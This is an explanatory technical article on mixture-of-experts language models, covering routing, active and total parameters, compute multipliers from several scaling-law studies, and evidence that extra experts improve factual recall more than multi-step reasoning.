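# Loss gains and reasoning gains in mixture-of-experts models, and what they imply for effective compute

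## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and what does effective compute measure?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that uses only a few of its many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for each piece of input. Most large language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. Inside a transformer, attention layers combine information across tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. An MoE model replaces a single feed-forward layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

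The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought it to large language models in 2017. It has since become standard. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the flagship models that use it.

Several research groups have found that adding experts lowers a language model's average prediction error and raises its scores on tests of factual recall, with little extra computation. On tests that require several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems, scores rise less, stall or fall. This complicates the use of "effective compute", which expresses a model's progress as an equivalent amount of training computation, because a single figure has to cover two abilities that no longer improve together.

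### One token through an MoE layer

A token reaches the layer as a vector x, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The first thing it meets is the router, a small matrix with one column for each expert. Multiplying x by this matrix gives one score per expert, s₁ to s_E for E experts. The layer keeps the k highest scores and drops the rest, a rule known as top-k routing. It then turns the surviving scores into weights that add up to 1:

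gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the k chosen experts only, and gᵢ = 0 for every other expert.

The output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x), where FFNᵢ is the i-th expert, an ordinary feed-forward network.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router's scores for a token are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The router picks the first and third experts because their scores are highest. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 times the first expert's result plus 0.27 times the third's. The computer doesn't run the second and fourth experts for this token, which saves computation. The next token may go to a different pair, and each later MoE layer has its own router.

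Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router is trained along with the rest of the model, and without a correction it can collapse into sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. Developers therefore usually add two penalties to the training objective. A load-balancing term spreads tokens across experts, and a "router z-loss" keeps the router's scores from growing too large. Both get small weights compared with the main term for prediction error; Nakamura and colleagues use 0.01 and 0.001, respectively.

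### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count can be much larger than its active count. The total includes every parameter the model stores, while the active count includes only those it uses for one token. These are the parameters in the chosen experts and in the parts of the model that every token passes through.

If the model's width is 1,000 and each expert consists of two matrices, one 1,000 by 4,000 and one 4,000 by 1,000, then each expert has 8 million parameters. With 64 experts, the layer stores 512 million parameters, and with k = 2 it uses 16 million of them for each token. The router adds 64,000 parameters and the accompanying attention layer adds about 4 million, all of them active. This block therefore has about 516 million total parameters and 20 million active ones.

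Doubling the number of experts to 128 raises the total to 1,028 million parameters, but the active count grows only by the router's 64,000 extra parameters. Raising k from 2 to 4 in the original block leaves the total at 516 million and increases the active count from 20 to 36 million. A designer can therefore choose how many parameters the model stores and how many it uses on each token almost independently, which a dense model does not allow.

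Sparsity is the share of experts that stay unused for a given token, 1 − k/E. Here it is 1 − 2/64, or about 97%. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that sparsity alone does not give the number of active parameters, because attention and other parts of the network are used for every token. For example, a model with ten of the invented blocks and an output layer for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 5.2 billion parameters. About 250 million of them, or nearly 5%, are active for each token, even though only 3% of the experts are.

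### Loss, perplexity and training compute

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, a quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives 0. Pretraining loss is the average of these errors. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were picking evenly among 7.4 tokens. Both depend on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text in the same way.

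Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. For a dense transformer the usual estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The 6 stands for the multiplications and additions that each parameter takes part in, two operations when the model makes its prediction and four when training works backwards from the error to adjust the parameters. For an MoE model the estimate becomes

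C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Abnar and colleagues checked this estimate against a more detailed count that adds up attention, experts and output layer separately. The two estimates stayed close at every sparsity level they used, and the gap shrank as models grew. Training the hypothetical model on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 250 million × 10 billion, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Using its total parameters instead of its active parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of about 21.

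FLOPs don't measure memory use or communication between chips, though. Idle experts still take up memory, and when experts are on different chips, tokens have to be sent between them. Abnar and colleagues leave out this overhead and warn that it could grow with sparsity. A saving in FLOPs can therefore overstate the saving in money or time.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general. To measure performance on a particular test, researchers can count correct answers or calculate task loss, which is the prediction error on only the tokens of the correct answer, given the question as context. Knowledge tasks, such as the trivia questions in TriviaQA, mainly require recalling facts, while reasoning tasks, such as the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, mainly require working through steps. The line between them is not always clear. Nakamura and colleagues group HellaSwag,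 in which the model has to find the sensible continuation of a short passage, with the memorization tests in their main analysis, but list it under "commonsense reasoning" in their description of the tests.

### The compute multiplier and effective compute

Suppose a new training method reaches the same result as an old one with a third of the compute. One way to put this is that the new method has a compute multiplier of 3, also called a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the definition in a general form. The multiplier is a function f such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Effective compute follows directly:

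effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier.

If an MoE model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, its effective compute is 3 × 10²¹ dense-model FLOPs.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the term in this sense early on, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same period, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, had fallen 25-fold. They multiplied the two figures to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times. They called this part of their paper speculative. They also raised a doubt directly relevant to MoE models, that the techniques behind the gain, including sparsity, might bring only small gains on "certain reasoning tasks".

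Finding a multiplier requires a curve that relates compute to results for the old method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for techniques that developers apply after training, and the same procedure applies to a change of architecture. One measures the results of both methods at the same compute C, then uses the curve to estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would have matched the new method's result. The multiplier is C′/C.

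Converting loss into effective compute can turn small differences in loss into large multipliers, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the small dense transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained, the part of the loss that training can remove was proportional to compute to the power −0.093, so ten times the compute cut it by about a fifth. On this curve, a new architecture that lowers this part of the loss by just 5% at equal compute has a compute multiplier of about 1.7.

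The same method can also have different multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and found a gap in compute efficiency of 7.9 times at a loose loss target and 29 times at a stricter one. The research group Epoch AI explains effective compute in its newsletter with two parallel lines, one for the old method and one for the new, and notes that this is a simplification. If the lines are not parallel, the multiplier changes with scale. It also changes with the choice of old method, so a multiplier for an MoE model means little unless the reader knows which dense model it was compared with.

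Whether two models match depends on the measure used to compare them. If the measure is pretraining loss, the result is loss-matched effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the losses of about 231 language models on standard bodies of text to estimate that better methods double effective compute roughly every eight months. Loss is an attractive measure because it changes smoothly and is available for nearly every model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on compute as a basis for regulation, gives the usual reason for trusting loss, which is that improvements in it tend to go with improvements in capabilities.

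Task-matched effective compute is based on the score on a particular task, so each task has its own version, and the versions can differ greatly. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a multiplier above 3,900 on instruction following and no gain on many other language tests. They caution that a multiplier of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute.

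The two versions agree if a test score depends only on pretraining loss, and in the same way for sparse and dense models. A sparse model that matches a dense one in loss then also matches it in score, so both versions give the same multiplier. If sparse and dense models with the same loss get different scores, the multipliers differ, and a figure based on loss will overstate or understate progress on that test. The task-matched multiplier also may not have a single value. If the old method's score levels off below the new one's, no amount of compute will close the gap. If scores rise and then fall, several amounts of compute can give the same score.

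The choice of measure has also come up in company policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since superseded, defined an effective-compute increase of K as an improvement "on relevant task(s)" equal to the improvement from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. A fourfold increase was one of the triggers for a full round of safety testing. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and described the method as an open research question. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) multiplies a threefold rise in compute by a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a ninefold "effective scaleup", but does not specify a measure for the efficiency gain.

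### Four ways to compare an MoE model with a dense one

We can only say whether an MoE model is better than another model once we specify what the two have in common. Studies use four different bases of comparison, illustrated here with the hypothetical model of 5.2 billion total and 250 million active parameters.

| Kept equal | Dense model to compare with | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | One with 250 million parameters | Do extra stored parameters help when each token costs about the same to process? |
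| Total parameters | One with 5.2 billion parameters | What does a model lose by leaving most of its parameters idle on each token? |
| Training compute | Any that takes 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train | Which design makes better use of a fixed training budget? |
| Pretraining loss | Any that reaches the same loss | Do models that predict text equally well also have the same skills? |

Comparing MoE and dense models at equal active parameters favors the MoE model most, because its extra experts add almost no FLOPs. Comparing them at equal total parameters favors it least, because the dense model uses about 21 times as much compute on every token. If the dense model does better in that comparison, the result is weak evidence about efficiency, but it matters to someone limited by memory.

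The first and third rows coincide if both models train on the same number of tokens, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Nakamura and colleagues trained all their models on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts at a fixed width and a fixed k hardly changed active parameters or training compute, but it lowered tokens per parameter, which is training tokens divided by total parameters. Doubling the experts roughly halves this ratio. Abnar and colleagues instead fixed the compute budget and let the number of tokens vary, so a model with fewer active parameters could train on more text.

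Compute multipliers come from comparing MoE and dense models at equal training compute. This comparison shows how much lower the MoE model's loss is for the same budget, and the dense model's loss curve converts that difference into a compute saving, which several groups have measured. The models can also be compared at equal loss, regardless of training compute. Any remaining difference in test scores then cannot come from one model predicting text better on average, so this comparison directly tests whether loss-matched effective compute carries over to a given task.

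## How much compute do experts save when loss is the yardstick?

Published estimates of how much compute experts save at equal pretraining loss range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of more than 10. Researchers mostly agree that the saving is real, but they disagree about its size because it depends on the dense model they compare against, the training budget, the width of the experts and how carefully they tune each model.

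### Loss at a fixed training budget

Abnar and colleagues trained MoE models at five budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with sparsity of 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 or 98%. Each model trained on as many tokens as its budget allowed, drawn from RedPajama, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. For each budget, they fitted loss as a smooth function of total parameters and sparsity, then looked for its lowest points.

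With no limit on total parameters, higher sparsity lowered the loss at every compute budget, up to the highest sparsity tested. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. A model that uses fewer FLOPs on each token can train on more tokens for the same budget, and its extra parameters give it more capacity to fit them.

The result changes if total parameters are fixed. More sparsity then takes away active parameters without adding any stored ones, and loss first falls and then rises. The best level depends on how large the model is for its budget. A large dense model uses up a small budget before it has trained on enough text, so sparsity helps by stretching the budget over more tokens. A small model already has plenty of tokens, and it loses more from doing less computation on each one. Up to about 500 million total parameters, dense models had the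 lowest loss at most budgets. At a given total size, the best sparsity generally fell as the budget grew. (One line in the paper's discussion gives the opposite trend, but the main analysis and the appendix both show a fall.)

### A formula for the loss

The usual scaling law for dense models, from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on the model Chinchilla, adds up three terms. One shrinks as parameters N increase, one shrinks as training tokens D increase, and a constant stands for the error that no amount of either can remove. Abnar and colleagues added two terms for sparsity S:

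L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N is the total parameter count. Their fitted values are:

| Coefficients | Exponents |
|---|---|
| a = 16,612.5 | α = 0.5962 |
| b = 5,455.67 | β = 0.3954 |
| c = 0.4598 | λ = −0.1666 |
| d = 17.26 | δ = 0.1603, γ = 0.1595 |
| e = 0.94 | |

Because λ is negative, the third term gets smaller as sparsity rises. In the fourth term, δ and γ are almost equal, so the term depends on roughly (1 − S) × N, which approximates the active parameter count. Storing more parameters and using more parameters therefore each lower the predicted loss separately.

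The formula has an R-squared of 99% on the models used to fit it, but 68% on the models with 98% sparsity, which Abnar and colleagues held out as a test. That is weak for a formula mainly used to predict loss at higher sparsity. The formula is also unreliable for models far from the best size for their compute budget, because they fitted it to models near that size. For a model with 300 million total parameters and 10²⁰ FLOPs, it predicts a lower loss at 50% sparsity (2.59) than for a dense model (2.62), whereas the fitted surfaces favor dense models of that size at most budgets.

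Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, later fitted a similar formula to about 150 MoE training runs at Amazon. They too found that loss fell with sparsity at a fixed FLOP budget throughout the range they covered. But their λ is positive, at 0.125, so the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data rises with sparsity, whereas it falls in Abnar and colleagues' formula. Sarkar and colleagues define sparsity by parameters instead of experts, and they warn that their data do not pin down λ. Neither formula is a good guide to what happens as sparsity approaches 100%.

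### A worked compute multiplier

This example compares a dense model with 0.1 billion parameters to an MoE model with 1 billion total parameters and 90% sparsity (S = 0.9), both trained on 20 billion tokens. If the active share of parameters is 1 − S, the MoE model also uses 0.1 billion parameters per token, and training either model takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The last column of the table below shows the dense model that matches the MoE model's loss.

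| Term | Dense, 0.1B | MoE, 1B total | Dense, 0.434B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 0.282 | 0.072 | 0.118 |
| Training tokens | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| Sparsity | 0.460 | 0.313 | 0.460 |
| Sparsity and parameters together | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.723 |
| Constant | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Loss (from unrounded terms) | 3.058 | 2.702 | 2.702 |

At equal compute, the MoE model's loss is 0.356 lower. About three-fifths of the difference comes from the MoE model's larger total parameter count and the rest from the sparsity term. The fourth term is nearly the same for both models because they have the same nominal active count.

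A dense model needs about 0.434 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.702 on the same 20 billion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 0.434 billion × 20 billion, or 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the compute multiplier is 5.2/1.2, or about 4.3. Adjusting the dense model's parameter count and number of training tokens at fixed compute barely changes this, because 0.434 billion parameters is already close to the best size for that compute budget.

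The multiplier is sensitive to small errors in the loss. The formula's typical error is about 0.024 on the data it was fitted to, and shifting the MoE model's loss by that much in either direction gives multipliers from 3.8 to 5.0. The typical error on the held-out models is about 0.076, which widens the range to between 3.0 and 6.7. The example's budget is also somewhat below the smallest that Abnar and colleagues used.

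A larger problem is that 1 − S only approximates the active share, since attention and the output layer are always active. With a width of 1,000 and the vocabulary of 50,432 tokens that Abnar and colleagues used, the output layer has about 50 million parameters. If the model's other 950 million parameters belong to experts, the active count is 145 million instead of 100 million, and the multiplier falls to 3.0. Another 50 million always-active parameters in attention would lower the multiplier to 2.3. These parts take up a smaller share of larger models, so the approximation improves with size.

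### Why the published savings differ

Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group (2025) directly measured the loss-matched multiplier, which they call "efficiency leverage", in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they kept the FLOPs per token constant and varied the total number of experts, so the share of active experts ran from 100% down to 0.8%. The models with the lowest share had the lowest loss at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

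They summarized the results in a formula for the multiplier. Leaving out a negligible term, and taking logarithms in the bases that reproduce their figures, it is

multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^(−p), where p = 0.0761 log₁₀C − 1.23 + 0.117 log₂G − 0.0167 (log₂G)².

A is the share of experts that are active, so 1 − A is the sparsity, and C is the training compute. G is granularity, which measures how narrow the experts are and equals twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert's inner layer. The constant 0.0163 makes the gains from extra sparsity taper off. At 10²² FLOPs and a granularity of 12, the formula gives about 7.2 when 3.1% of experts are active, but only about 14 as that share approaches zero.

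For 10% active experts, a granularity of 2 and the worked example's 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, this formula gives a multiplier of 2.0. Abnar and colleagues' formula gave 4.3 at the same nominal sparsity and compute. Much of the gap may come from how the FLOPs are counted. Tian and colleagues calculate attention FLOPs exactly, and including a plausible number of always-active parameters lowers the Abnar figure to 2.3. The architectures and training data also differ, so the closeness of 2.0 and 2.3 may be partly luck.

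The training budget also has a large effect. With 3.1% of experts active and a granularity of 12, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a compute multiplier of 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 7.2 at 10²². This is compatible with Abnar and colleagues' finding that loss fell with sparsity at about the same rate whatever the budget, because dense models improve more slowly at larger budgets and so need more compute to match the same reduction in loss. If the dense curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small models continued to larger ones, a loss reduction of 0.1 would correspond to a multiplier of 2.1 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 3.3 at 10²¹.

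In an early study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark and colleagues found that the advantage of MoE models shrank as models grew and would disappear beyond a certain size. However, they trained all their models on the same amount of text, which can leave the MoE models undertrained. In Tian and colleagues' fits, the best MoE model for 10²⁰ FLOPs trains on about 34 billion tokens, compared with about 22 billion for the best dense model. Krajewski and colleagues made a related objection in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). They varied both the length of training and the size of the experts, and found that MoE models could beat dense ones at any compute budget.

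Krajewski and colleagues also reported savings of more than 10 times, while Tian and colleagues usually measured less than 10. Tian and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the earlier study started from a sparser design, with 1 in 64 experts active instead of 1 in 32, which raises the saving. Second, it used a single set of training settings, whereas they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each budget. Fixed settings can distort a comparison because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch, so MoE models do best with larger batches. Third, the two groups define granularity differently, so the same value means experts half as wide in Tian and colleagues' study.

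The studies also disagree about how narrow experts should be. Krajewski and colleagues found that narrower experts always lowered the loss. Tian and colleagues found that the loss was lowest at a granularity of around 12 and then rose, and that it rose sooner when the router spread tokens unevenly. Sarkar and colleagues saw the benefit level off between 3 and 6 on the same scale. In Tian and colleagues' formula, raising the granularity from 2 to 12 increases the multiplier from 5.3 to 7.2 (at 10²² FLOPs, with 3.1% of experts active).

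To test their prediction at a larger scale, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about 7.2 times as much compute. The dense model's loss fell faster early on, but by the end the two were almost equal. The paper describes the remaining gap inconsistently, with the MoE model slightly ahead in the introduction but nearly matching the dense model, to within about 0.01, in the section on training. If it was behind by that much, the same extended dense curve would reduce the multiplier from 7.2 to about 6.2. Either way, the test supports a large saving at compute budgets well beyond those used to fit the formula, though it compares only one pair of models.

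The lowest multiplier in common use is 2, from Gundlach and colleagues' account of algorithmic progress. They ran no MoE experiments and took 2 as an upper bound from earlier work. One of their sources found slightly less than 2 for image models. Another suggested much less in comparisons at equal compute, and a third reported larger gains but did not hold compute equal. They apply the same multiplier at every scale and leave out improvements after 2023, including better ways to scale up the number of experts. The figure is a cautious estimate for older designs and probably understates what a well-tuned, very sparse model saves today.

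| Source | Sparsity | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss-matched multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues, worked example | 90% | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3, or about 2.3 with always-active parts counted |
| Tian and colleagues, granularity 2 | 90% | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 |
| Tian and colleagues, granularity 12 | 96.9% | 10²⁰ | 4.6 |
| Tian and colleagues, granularity 12 | 96.9% | 10²² | 7.2 |
| Tian and colleagues, Ling-mini-beta | 96.6% | 5 × 10²¹ | About 6 to 7 |
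| Krajewski and colleagues | About 98% | Various | More than 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from earlier studies | Various | Various | At most 2 |

The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese MoE model, also worked out a scaling law for sparsity before settling on its design. They held active parameters fixed, as Sarkar and colleagues note, so the law shows what extra experts add at a given compute per token, but it doesn't give a multiplier relative to dense models.

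### What the FLOP count leaves out

All these multipliers count only FLOPs, not memory or communication. Ling-mini-beta needs about a seventh of the dense model's FLOPs but stores 2.9 times as many parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that is 35 gigabytes instead of 12, and training needs several times more memory for the optimizer state. But Tian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ludziejewski and colleagues in which MoE models could beat dense ones even with memory or total parameters capped.

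Communication overhead is harder to estimate. Chips may sit idle while tokens travel to experts on other chips and the results come back. The experts' calculations are also inefficient, because each expert receives only a small part of the batch and graphics processors (GPUs) run much closer to their top speed on large multiplications. If a group of chips processes 8,192 tokens at once and the router picks 2 of 96 experts for each token, an expert gets about 171 tokens on average, whereas a dense layer would process all 8,192 in one multiplication.

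Sarkar and colleagues combined their loss formula with a model of how fast a given cluster can train each design. They based the speed model on timings of individual operations on Nvidia B200 GPUs. With 512 GPUs, they estimated that the sparsest design would take 1.70 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one. Making the experts narrower slowed training even more, by a factor of up to 2.66. The designs with the lowest loss per FLOP were also the slowest to run.

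They then fixed the number of GPUs and the training time instead of the FLOPs. With 32 GPUs and five days, for example, the sparsest designs could not finish the 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs that an ordinary scaling law would assign them. The best sparsity moved from the upper limit of their data, 98.5% of parameters inactive, to a point below it, and the predicted loss improved by 0.031. For clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs and training times of 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity was between about 91.5% and 96.3%. Hardware constraints therefore limit the best sparsity in a way that a FLOP budget alone does not, but the limit is high. In a search for the best model that 256 GPUs could train in 20 days, the selected model used 36% fewer FLOPs than a less sparse alternative and still had a lower predicted loss.

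These penalties come mostly from the speed model, and the real training runs suggest it may overstate them. Sarkar and colleagues trained two models with the same depth, expert width and active parameter count (8.5 billion), one with 32 experts per layer and the other with 128. The speed model predicted that the sparser one would run 1.56 times slower per FLOP, but it measured only about 1.08 times slower. Their training software was fairly basic, and better software could reduce the penalty further.

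Dividing the multiplier of 7.2 by these slowdowns gives a saving in GPU time of roughly 4.2 times with the estimated slowdown of 1.70, and 6.7 times with the measured slowdown of 1.08. Both slowdowns are relative to a less sparse MoE model, so the slowdown relative to a dense model could be larger.

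## Do extra experts help factual recall more than reasoning?

In most comparisons so far, extra experts help factual recall more than reasoning, though how much more depends on what the sparse and dense models have in common. Researchers at Google noticed this pattern in 2021 in models they had fine-tuned (trained further on examples of a particular task). In 2024, a group based mainly at Harvard tested it more directly, using artificial tasks and models they pretrained themselves.

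### Early signs in fine-tuned models

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the MoE layer by sending each token to a single expert. Its models build on T5, an earlier Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Switch-Base has about 7 billion parameters, with 128 experts in every second feed-forward layer, but needs the same FLOPs per token as the dense T5-Base, which has 223 million parameters. Switch-Large (26 billion) likewise matches T5-Large (739 million) in FLOPs per token. All four models were trained on 576 billion tokens of web text, so the two models in each pair used about the same training compute.

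Fedus and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on a range of tests. The first three tests in the table are "closed-book", meaning the model has to answer a factual question with no text to consult.

| Test | T5-Base | Switch-Base | T5-Large | Switch-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 24.5 | 30.7 | 29.5 | 36.9 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 25.8 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 31.3 |
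| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 75.1 | 79.5 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| ANLI (logical inference) | 51.8 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 56.7 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 35.5 | 32.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 |

These scores don't show a general weakness at reasoning. At the smaller size, the experts added an average of 2.7 points on the three factual tests and 3.0 points on the other five. At the larger size, the averages were 4.3 and 1.0. That gap favors facts, but much of it comes from the gain on TriviaQA and a drop on ARC Easy. Fedus and colleagues read the table as evidence of gains in both reasoning and knowledge.

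The contrast was clearer in a much larger model. Switch-XXL has 395 billion parameters but uses the same FLOPs per token as T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion. After 500,000 training steps, its pretraining loss was 1.008, against 1.095 for T5-XXL. It also beat T5-XXL on all three factual tests, scoring 47.5 against 42.9 on TriviaQA, 41.0 against 37.2 on Web Questions and 34.4 against 32.8 on Natural Questions. But on SuperGLUE, which Fedus and colleagues treat as a reasoning test, it scored 87.5, below T5's 89.3. They concluded that pretraining gains carried over "better to knowledge-based tasks, than reasoning-tasks".

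They called this a preliminary assessment, and the comparison was uneven. Because training was sometimes unstable, they fine-tuned a version of Switch-XXL that had seen 503 billion tokens, about half as many as T5-XXL. They also fine-tuned it on all the tasks together instead of one at a time. One result points the other way, since Switch-XXL scored 65.7 on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, when the previous record was 49.4.

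Fedus and colleagues also plotted test scores against pretraining perplexity. At the same perplexity, small and medium-sized sparse and dense models scored about the same on SuperGLUE, but among the largest models, the dense ones tended to score higher. On TriviaQA, the sparse Switch models scored higher than dense models with the same perplexity. The plots include few large models, and Fedus and colleagues note that confirming either pattern would take more data, which was expensive to collect.

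Results from another of their models, Switch-C, suggest a possible cause. Switch-C has 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer. It has four times as many parameters as Switch-XXL but uses only about a seventh of the FLOPs on each sequence. Its pretraining loss was nearly as low (1.043), but it scored 87.7 on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer appears in an accompanying passage, while Switch-XXL scored 89.6. The extra parameters seemed to make up for the reduced computation more fully in pretraining loss than on SQuAD. Fedus and colleagues described the relation between fine-tuning quality, FLOPs per token and parameter count as poorly understood.

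Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022) wrote in their survey, *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, that at a given pretraining perplexity, sparse models had fine-tuned worse than dense ones on reasoning tasks and better on knowledge-heavy ones. They also cited a 2021 study by Artetxe and colleagues in which MoE models fine-tuned worse than dense ones on several tests, including WinoGrande, where the Switch models had made some of their largest gains.

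Fine-tuning makes these results hard to interpret. A fine-tuning dataset may have only a few hundred examples, and a model with thirty times as many parameters can more easily overfit, learning the examples themselves instead of a rule that works on new ones. Zoph and colleagues' *ST-MoE* (2022) presented evidence of this from two tasks, one with 250 training examples and one with 138,000. The review adds that the best fine-tuning settings for sparse and dense models can differ widely, so settings chosen for dense models can hide a sparse model's gains.

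Zoph and colleagues' MoE model later set records on SuperGLUE, WinoGrande and other reasoning tests. Fedus and colleagues report in their review that it beat PaLM, a dense Google model with 540 billion parameters, on SuperGLUE with about a twentieth of the pretraining compute. So part of the early weakness at reasoning was a fine-tuning problem that developers could fix. But the model had fewer and larger experts than Switch-C, so its success doesn't show that very sparse models can reason as well as their loss would suggest.

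### Phone books and shortest paths

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) instead trained models from scratch on two artificial tasks. One requires only recall, and the other requires reasoning about an example the model has never seen. All the models had 12 layers. The dense models had widths of 256, 512 or 1,024. The MoE models had widths of 256 or 512, 8 to 64 experts per layer, and a router that picked two for each token.

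For the recall task, they generated phone books of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, with 100,000 to 3 million entries. They trained a model on a whole book and then asked it for the numbers of 1,000 people in it, counting an answer only if every digit was right. The numbers have no pattern to learn, and a blind guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right. Eight random digits carry about 27 bits of information, so the model has to store about 27 million bits in its parameters to hold all the numbers in a million-entry book. Each model's result was the size of the largest book on which it answered at least 90% of the questions correctly.

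How much a model could memorize depended on its total parameters. MoE models memorized as much as dense models with the same total, even when the router picked only 2 of 64 experts for each token. Jelassi and colleagues report that an MoE model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense one with ten times as many. The general pattern doesn't depend on this comparison, which seems inconsistent with their description of the experiment. The largest dense model they list, with 12 layers and a width of 1,024, would have fewer than 100 million parameters by the usual count, so the comparison presumably involves a larger model that they didn't list.

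For the other task, the model reads a list of the connections in a random network of 50 points, then two of the points, and must write the shortest path between them. Jelassi and colleagues trained on a million examples and tested on 1,000 new ones. Accuracy depended on active parameters. Dense models improved substantially with width, while adding experts at a fixed width brought only limited and inconsistent gains. A dense model therefore beat an MoE model with the same total parameter count.

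The experiment can't show which feature of the wider models explains their better results. With the number of layers and k fixed, the active parameter count depends only on width, so computation per token rises with it. Widening a dense model also enlarges its attention layers, while adding experts does not. Jelassi and colleagues favor width as the explanation, partly because they proved that a one-layer model needs a minimum width to solve a related network problem, however many experts it has. Scoring also required an exact match with the reference path, so a different path of the same length apparently counted as a mistake.

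### Pretraining on language and mathematics

Jelassi and colleagues then moved to ordinary pretraining. They trained one set of models on general text and another on mathematical text, with about 63 billion tokens for each model. These models had 20 layers, and the router again picked two experts per token. The MoE models had 8 to 64 experts per layer, apart from one extra model of width 256 with 256 experts, which they added because its total parameter count is close to that of the dense model of width 2,048. Jelassi and colleagues give the model sizes on their conference poster:

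| Width | Dense model, parameters | MoE models, active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 million | 18 million |
| 512 | 49 million | 58 million |
| 1,024 | 159 million | 200 million |
| 2,048 | 569 million | No MoE model |
| 4,096 | 2.1 billion | No MoE model |

They tested the models without further fine-tuning and averaged the scores within each of three categories. World knowledge covered five question-answering tests, including TriviaQA. Commonsense covered nine tests, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the two ARC sets. Mathematics covered five tests, including GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems.

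At equal total parameters, MoE and dense models did about equally well on world knowledge, whatever the MoE model's width, but the MoE models did worse on commonsense and mathematics. The claim that MoE models are worse at reasoning is based on this comparison, in which the dense model uses far more computation. The dense model of width 2,048 uses 569 million parameters on every token, while the MoE model with 256 experts uses 18 million. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the dense model had about 32 times as much training compute. We would expect it to reason better with that much more compute, but it is surprising that it did almost no better on factual questions.

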